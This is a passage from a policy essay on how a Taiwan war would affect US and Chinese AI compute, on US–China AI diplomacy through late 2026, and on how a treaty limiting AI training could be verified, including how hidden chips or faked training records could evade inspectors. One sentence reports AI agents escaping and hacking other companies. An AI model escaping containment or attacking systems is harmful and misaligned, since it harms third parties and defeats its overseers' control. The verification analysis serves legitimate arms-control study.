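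These figures are for a full year, but Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last only a few months and that a blockade would end much sooner than a year. The figures are therefore better for comparing countries than for predicting actual losses. China would lose 1.7 times as large a share of its economy as the United States in a war and 2.8 times as large a share in a blockade, so attacking Taiwan to gain an advantage in AI would damage the rest of China's economy.

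### What would keep running

TSMC's Arizona plants would be the most useful ones left for American AI. But their wafers still go back to Taiwan to be cut into separate chips, tested and packaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could be inching closer to making 'all American' chips*.

TSMC plans to have its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to TrendForce, though some other reports say 2028. Amkor, an American packaging company, is also building a site in Peoria, Arizona, that TSMC expects to use. If a war began before these plants opened, TSMC's Arizona fab could keep making and storing wafers, but American developers would have to wait for the chips to be packaged. The war could also delay the packaging plants if they needed machines or specialists from Taiwan.

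Samsung and Intel would still have advanced fabs. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors, based on 2024 figures, well below the commonly cited 90%. But much of the remaining 38% makes chips for phones and personal computers. Samsung produces about a third of its own mobile processors, and Intel supplies over 70% of PC processors, so PC makers would lose less revenue than phone makers. AI developers have no comparable second supplier.

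Governments could order some of these fabs to switch to AI chips. Engineers would first have to adapt designs such as Nvidia's to a different manufacturing process, which takes time, and the chips would still need high-bandwidth memory. South Korea makes most of that memory, and its economy shrinks by 23% in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario as fighting disrupts nearby shipping. Samsung would be much better able to help during a blockade of Taiwan alone than during a regional war.

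Chinese fabs would probably suffer less. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that an enemy would struggle to stop Chinese production without bombing the plants. Huawei already has a separate supply chain, and it doesn't rely on new EUV machines that a war could cut off. But Chinese manufacturers use Taiwanese materials and packaging too. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would leave them short of 30% of the chips they need, compared with 65% to 75% outside China. China would reduce its shortage by keeping its own chips at home.

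### How long a larger stock would last

If Taiwan stopped making chips tomorrow, American data centres would still have the chips already installed. To illustrate how long the American lead in compute might last, suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, roughly the shares that the AI Futures Project estimated for 2024, and only China can add more.

If China's stock doubles each year, it reaches 30 units after one year, 60 after two and 120 after three, passing the American total after about 2.3 years. If it grows by 50% a year, China needs about four years. In general, the time needed to draw level is

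*t* = log(*A* / *C*) / log(1 + *g*)

where *A* and *C* are the American and Chinese stocks at the start and *g* is China's annual growth rate.

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. China's growth rates are what remains after its own chips have worn out.

| Assumption | Years to draw level if China doubles its stock yearly | Years if China's stock grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
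| Only China adds chips | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| The United States adds 15 units a year | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| The United States adds nothing and loses 10% of its stock a year | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| The United States adds 15 units a year and loses 10% of its stock | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| War halves China's growth rate | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| China loses a third of its compute at the start | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| The United States starts with 16 times China's compute | 4.0 | 6.8 |

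Even modest American production would delay China considerably. Without a war, the United States would expect to add more than 170 units in the first year if its AI compute grew at the recent worldwide rate of about 3.3-fold a year. Adding only 15, less than a tenth of that, would still delay China by about eight months in the faster case and nearly two years in the slower one. Getting Arizona's wafers packaged could therefore matter more than the state's small share of world production suggests.

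Chip failures would favour China, because the United States has more chips to lose and fewer ways to replace them. The 10% figure is invented, and the true rate would depend on how hard developers ran their chips and whether they could get spare parts. Companies normally retire working chips because newer ones are much better, so they would keep old chips longer if no newer ones were coming.

Shortages of memory, materials or machine parts would slow the growth of China's compute supply, and a war would probably cut off its smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres at once. The sixth row shows a mild version of this cutoff, since smuggling and renting may have supplied about half of the compute available to Chinese AI companies. If China lost half its stock and doubled the rest every year, it would still need 3.3 years to draw level.

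The last row uses the more recent estimate of the two countries' compute. Under that estimate, a quick Chinese recovery is much less likely. The estimate also affects which growth rate is plausible. If the world has 100 units of compute and its stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, manufacturers add 230 units. Nvidia would supply roughly 150 of them if it kept about two-thirds of the market. If Huawei produces 4% as much as Nvidia, as Anthropic estimates for 2026, China would add about six.

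Adding six units would increase a stock of 15 by 40% but more than double a stock of five, so the most believable cases pair the slower growth rate with the larger stock and the faster rate with the smaller one. In both cases, China would need about four years if the United States added nothing. This calculation combines estimates from several sources and leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, so it could easily be wrong by a year or more.

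Equal compute wouldn't immediately mean equal AI either, because American developers would have spent those years running experiments on a larger stock of chips. Developers in both countries could also pool their chips. A rough estimate is that each doubling of the ratio between the two stocks shifts the lead by about three months. China would therefore gain about three months in each year that it doubled its stock while the American stock stayed the same. That is slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but fast enough to eliminate a lead of several months within a few years.

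### Why estimates of recovery time disagree

Published estimates of how long recovery would take range from months to about 15 years, largely because they describe different kinds of recovery.

The shortest recovery estimate is for a blockade that leaves the fabs undamaged, with their staff and machines still in place. Bloomberg Economics thinks recovery could begin as soon as the blockade ended, but fabs that had sat idle for lack of supplies might need months to restart exports.

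The essay on war timelines cites two much longer estimates. One is that TSMC's competitors would take 20 months to catch up with it. The other is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The first concerns when another company could make equally good chips, and the second concerns total supply after a much wider collapse. Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still produce only a fraction of what the world had lost.

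The recovery time depends heavily on how fast plants elsewhere expand. Suppose the surviving plants can make 38% of what the world made before the war. If they expand by 50% a year, they restore the old total in about 2.4 years. At 25% a year they need 4.3 years, and at 15% nearly seven. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* describes a fictional war with a recovery of more than four years, which is close to the middle case. For AI chips the starting point would be much lower than 38%, unless governments diverted capacity from phones and computers.

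ASML would affect all of these rates, because every new leading-edge fab needs its machines. If the war didn't disrupt ASML or its suppliers, the company could send machines meant for Taiwan to plants in Arizona, South Korea or Japan. If a wider war also damaged South Korean fabs, closed shipping routes and cut off minerals from China, the world would have fewer plants to expand and fewer supplies for expanding them. For recovery to take 15 years, something like this would have to happen, and TSMC would also have to lose many of its engineers, whose knowledge other companies couldn't simply buy. If the war were confined to Taiwan, recovery would more likely take several years.

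Even restoring production to its old level wouldn't undo the loss for AI, because developers had expected supply to keep multiplying. If the world's stock would have grown 3.3-fold a year, two years without growth would leave it about an eleventh as large as it would otherwise have been.

### Who would gain

Losing Taiwan's chip plants in a war would set both countries back in absolute terms. Suppose that in a year of peace the American stock of compute would have grown from 75 to about 248 units, and China's from 15 to about 50. If war leaves the United States with 90 units and China with 30, the United States has 64% less compute than it expected and China has 39% less. If China's stock grows by only half, to 22.5 units, China has 55% less. Both countries would be considerably poorer, and further from superintelligence if it depends on huge amounts of compute.

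China would probably gain relative to the United States, as long as its own fabs survived. In this example, the American stock goes from five times China's to three or four times within a year. China would keep catching up until American supplies recovered, and whether it drew level first would depend on how quickly its chipmakers increased output compared with the new plants in Arizona and elsewhere. The United States would probably still have more compute if superintelligence arrived within two years of the attack, but not necessarily if it arrived after five.

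China could also lose this relative gain if the United States attacked its fabs. The essay on war timelines suggests that if China disabled American fabs, perhaps with a cyberattack, the United States would probably do the same to Chinese ones. With nobody making new chips, the country with the larger existing stock would have the advantage for as long as the chips kept working. An American president who feared being overtaken might see that as a reason to attack Chinese fabs, even at the risk of a much larger war.

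## Can the two governments make an agreement and check it?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. They had not agreed to limit how powerful AI systems could become or how fast companies could develop them. Such a limit would require verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the other was complying.

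### From Lima to Washington

The two governments made their clearest commitment on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. The leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. AI could still interpret radar data or recommend a launch, and neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the commitment. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war.

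The truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan on 30 October 2025 was about trade, but its terms are much more precise than anything the two countries have agreed on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, end retaliation against American chip companies and "effectively eliminate" export controls on rare earths. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, the United States would suspend its higher tariffs and delay its rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, both until 10 November 2026.

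Beijing described its side of the bargain as suspending the new controls it had announced that October, which is much less than eliminating them all. The dispute has continued, and shortly before the G20 summit in December 2026, Sky News Arabia reported an American complaint that China had not kept its promise to ease rare-earth supplies. If the two governments can't agree on whether rare earths are moving freely through customs, they will find it much harder to agree on whether someone has secretly trained a model.

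When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* points out that the American fact sheet left out Taiwan, which had reportedly featured prominently in the leaders' private talks. By September both governments had added "respect" to the formula. Beijing listed the formula first among the achievements of Xi's visit to Washington, ahead of anything on AI.

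The two governments made their main AI commitments during Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials had already met in New York to discuss sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, both describing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing called it AI and promised the exchange "in November".

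Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House fact sheet doesn't specify which agencies would run the AI channel or which incidents would justify using it.

Even so, the channel could be valuable. OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked other companies in July 2026. If similar agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American operation. A quick call from Washington could help, if Beijing believed it. The channel doesn't require either country to admit inspectors or give up any AI capability, which probably explains why it was easier to agree on than a limit.

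The leaders seemed to want different things from the talks. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that Xi asked the two countries to draw on each other's AI strengths instead of guarding against each other. That sounds like a request for easier access to American technology.

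### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the largest claim about the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chooses its own target would fall under a rule about all military decisions but might not fall under one limited to major actions.

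Beijing's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions or record Trump agreeing to human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no safety mechanism.

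Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

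Bessent may well be right that the leaders agreed, since China had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons. But his wording is an American official's account of a conversation, and Washington would struggle to hold China to it unless Beijing confirms it. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention a session.

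Reports conflict on whether the leaders extended the Busan truce in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to "maintain" it. Bessent had announced an extension to 10 January 2027 two months earlier, on 23 September, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China put its part into effect on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). No published account of the Shenzhen meeting gives a later expiry date, so "maintain" most likely meant observing the truce until January.

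A longer truce therefore depends on the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump is likely to meet Xi one-on-one there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. AI safety may get little time at the summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks Beijing's priority is to stop Washington from adding more export controls, such as November's rule on rented chips. She says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing's negotiators need to work "night and day" before Miami.

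### Counting chips

A treaty has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Chips are the most promising candidate, because training a powerful model takes thousands of them and only a few plants can make them.

Inspectors could start with factory records of how many wafers a fab processes and how many finished chips a packaging plant ships. Manufacturers would enter each chip's serial number in a shared register, and owners would report every sale or move. Inspectors would then visit randomly chosen sites to check that the chips were there. They could also compare the chip totals with sales of high-bandwidth memory, since each model of AI chip needs a fixed amount.

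These checks could reveal missing chips or unreported production, but not what anyone was using a chip for. They would also expose customer lists, production volumes and perhaps yields, which chipmakers guard closely. Manufacturers already keep most of the necessary records, so a register of new chips would be fairly easy to start. Registering chips already in use would be harder, especially smuggled ones, whose owners have good reason not to report them.

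A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip isn't in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may just be busy, and the method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key.

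Chinese law may make even ordinary checks on suppliers difficult. According to Sky News Arabia, the US government recently warned that new Chinese regulations create risks for companies that try to verify their supply chains. Beijing denied that the rules target any country. A treaty would need to exempt inspectors and the companies that help them from these rules.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

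Satellites can spot a large data centre while it is being built, because it needs a substation, heavy power lines and a lot of cooling. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 100,000 chips use 100 megawatts before cooling. Infrared cameras can detect the waste heat, and electricity records can help confirm what a building is. Finding data centres this way is the most mature step, since both countries already watch each other from space. It doesn't require either side to hand over secrets.

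Satellites can't reliably distinguish an AI data centre from one that stores video. They may also miss a few thousand chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and they would find fewer data centres if countries hid them to protect them from sabotage.

On-site inspectors could settle many of these doubts by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with the register and tracing the cables. Governments have decades of experience inspecting nuclear and chemical plants, but the United States and China have never opened their AI data centres to each other's inspectors. A visit would also reveal a site's layout, cooling and security, which would help someone planning theft or sabotage. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed route and allowing only jointly approved equipment.

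### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector who has found and counted every chip still doesn't know whether the owner is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

One way to check a developer's record of a training run uses the copies of the model that developers routinely save during training. The developer gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy but doesn't reveal its contents. Later the inspectors pick some stretches of the training at random and repeat each one, starting from the copy saved at its beginning. If they don't arrive at the next saved copy, the developer's record is false.

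If a developer has faked 2% of the stretches of a training run, inspectors who repeat 100 randomly chosen stretches have an 87% chance of finding at least one fake. Repeating 200 raises the chance to 98%, so inspectors can leave most of the training unchecked. But these checks cover only the chips the developer has declared. Different chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat might exploit.

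Repeating the training also requires the model, its data and the developer's code, which are the secrets China is most often accused of stealing. The calculation could run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the results match, but each country would have to be sure the other had not tampered with it. Researchers have designed such schemes, but no two rival governments have used one on a frontier model.

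Limiting the connections between chips would expose much less of a developer's work. Chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. A treaty could require owners to keep chips in small groups with slow links between them, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing the model. The limit would become less reliable as developers learned to train over slower links. It would also work less well against training that consists largely of having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, because that looks much like ordinary use.

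Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI would be even harder to verify. Inspectors would have to judge the purpose of thousands of small experiments, including ones that produced a better algorithm without a large training run.

### How many hidden chips would matter?

The number of chips needed to reach a training limit is

*N* = *L* / (*r* × *t*)

where *L* is the limit in FLOP, *r* is how many operations each chip usefully performs per second, and *t* is the time in seconds. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The last column of the table assumes that a country has 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly China's stock if it had about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025.

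| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | H100s needed in 90 days | One-year figure as a share of 900,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 | 320 | 0.01% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 790 | 3,200 | 0.1% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 7,900 | 32,000 | 0.9% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79,000 | 320,000 | 9% |

Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed the lowest of these limits. Someone could reach it in a year with 80 hidden chips, which fit in ten ordinary AI servers. Inspectors who accounted for 99.9% of the country's chips could still miss 900, more than ten times as many as a cheat would need. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 900 hidden chips would be far too few to reach it in a year. A cheat with 79,000 chips would need about 79 megawatts of power, and satellites would have a much better chance of spotting an operation that large.

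This seems to favour a high limit, but breaking a low one may do little harm, since even DeepSeek's R1 exceeded the lowest limit. If training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 900 hidden chips would need 88 years to do it. A low limit therefore leaves a wide margin between cheating that inspectors might miss and cheating that could threaten another country.

Better algorithms would shrink that margin. If the computation needed to train the dangerous model kept falling fourfold a year, in line with Amodei's estimate for training costs, then after three years 900 chips could train it in about 17 months. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose, because ideas can't be counted like chips.

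A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With all 900,000 working together at the same efficiency, it could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a month. Connecting them would take longer, particularly if the treaty kept them in small groups with slow links. The other country would use that time to respond, so limiting the connections between chips could matter as much as searching for hidden ones.

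Imperfect verification can be enough to make restraint sensible. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a government that saw a 40% chance of disaster in racing alone needed to be 50% confident that its rival would hold back before restraint made sense. Suppose Washington starts out 40% confident that China is complying, and its checks would catch 70% of cheating without raising false alarms. If Washington finds no cheating, its confidence should rise to 69%. If the checks would catch only 20% of cheating, finding none should raise its confidence only to 45%, which is still below the 50% it needs.

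### The nuclear precedent

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections annually. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, covers hid the warheads' design. AI inspectors would likewise need to check models without exposing their secrets.

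The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to develop ways of checking arms agreements. Their first limits on strategic weapons, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. They didn't agree to extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987, 15 years later. An AI agreement could likewise begin with satellites and chip records, but superintelligence might arrive within ten years, before inspections were agreed if they took as long again.

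The arrangements can also collapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It has no agreed successor involving China, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said nobody would force the three countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

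China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow to 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). China could make the same objection to a freeze on AI chips, since the United States may have 16 times as much computing power as China. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for China to accept because the same number would apply to both countries.

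Countries may also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than they could have by cheating on the nuclear ones, as Aschenbrenner warns. A stolen model can be copied over the internet, unlike a warhead, so a country could pass every chip inspection while using a model that another country had trained.

Chemical weapons may be a closer comparison, because the factories that could make them mostly make ordinary products. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, including Chinese ones, so China doesn't reject foreign inspectors on principle. But an AI developer has more to lose from an inspection than a chemical company does, because its most valuable product fits on a few hard drives and would be easier to steal.

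### Would Taiwan make counting easier?

The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan would make a US–China agreement technically easier to check. A small team with access to TSMC's fabs and Taiwan's packaging plants could count most of the world's new AI chips before they spread across thousands of data centres. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, have to watch mines, reactors and enrichment plants in many countries.

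Counting chips from TSMC's records would mostly help China check the United States, because those records don't include the chips SMIC makes for Huawei on the mainland. To check China, the United States would need inspectors in Chinese fabs, and China would probably ask for equal access to TSMC.

Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors, who could learn manufacturing secrets as well as production figures. China might not trust a count by Taiwanese or American officials. Inspectors from other countries could do the count instead. Sales of ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory would also give Beijing some independent evidence about TSMC's output.

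Taiwan's status complicates any agreement, since Beijing won't sign a treaty that treats the island as a state. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades without recognising it as a country, under an arrangement involving the United States. Chip inspectors could work on similar terms if Taipei agreed.

Taiwan will become less useful for counting chips as production spreads. New plants in Arizona, Japan and South Korea would add work for inspectors, but they would all be in the United States or countries friendly to it. Growth at SMIC would matter more, because its chips can't be counted in Taiwan. The two governments would therefore find it easier to agree on a reliable count while SMIC's output is still small, but China may prefer to wait until it has more chips to bargain with.
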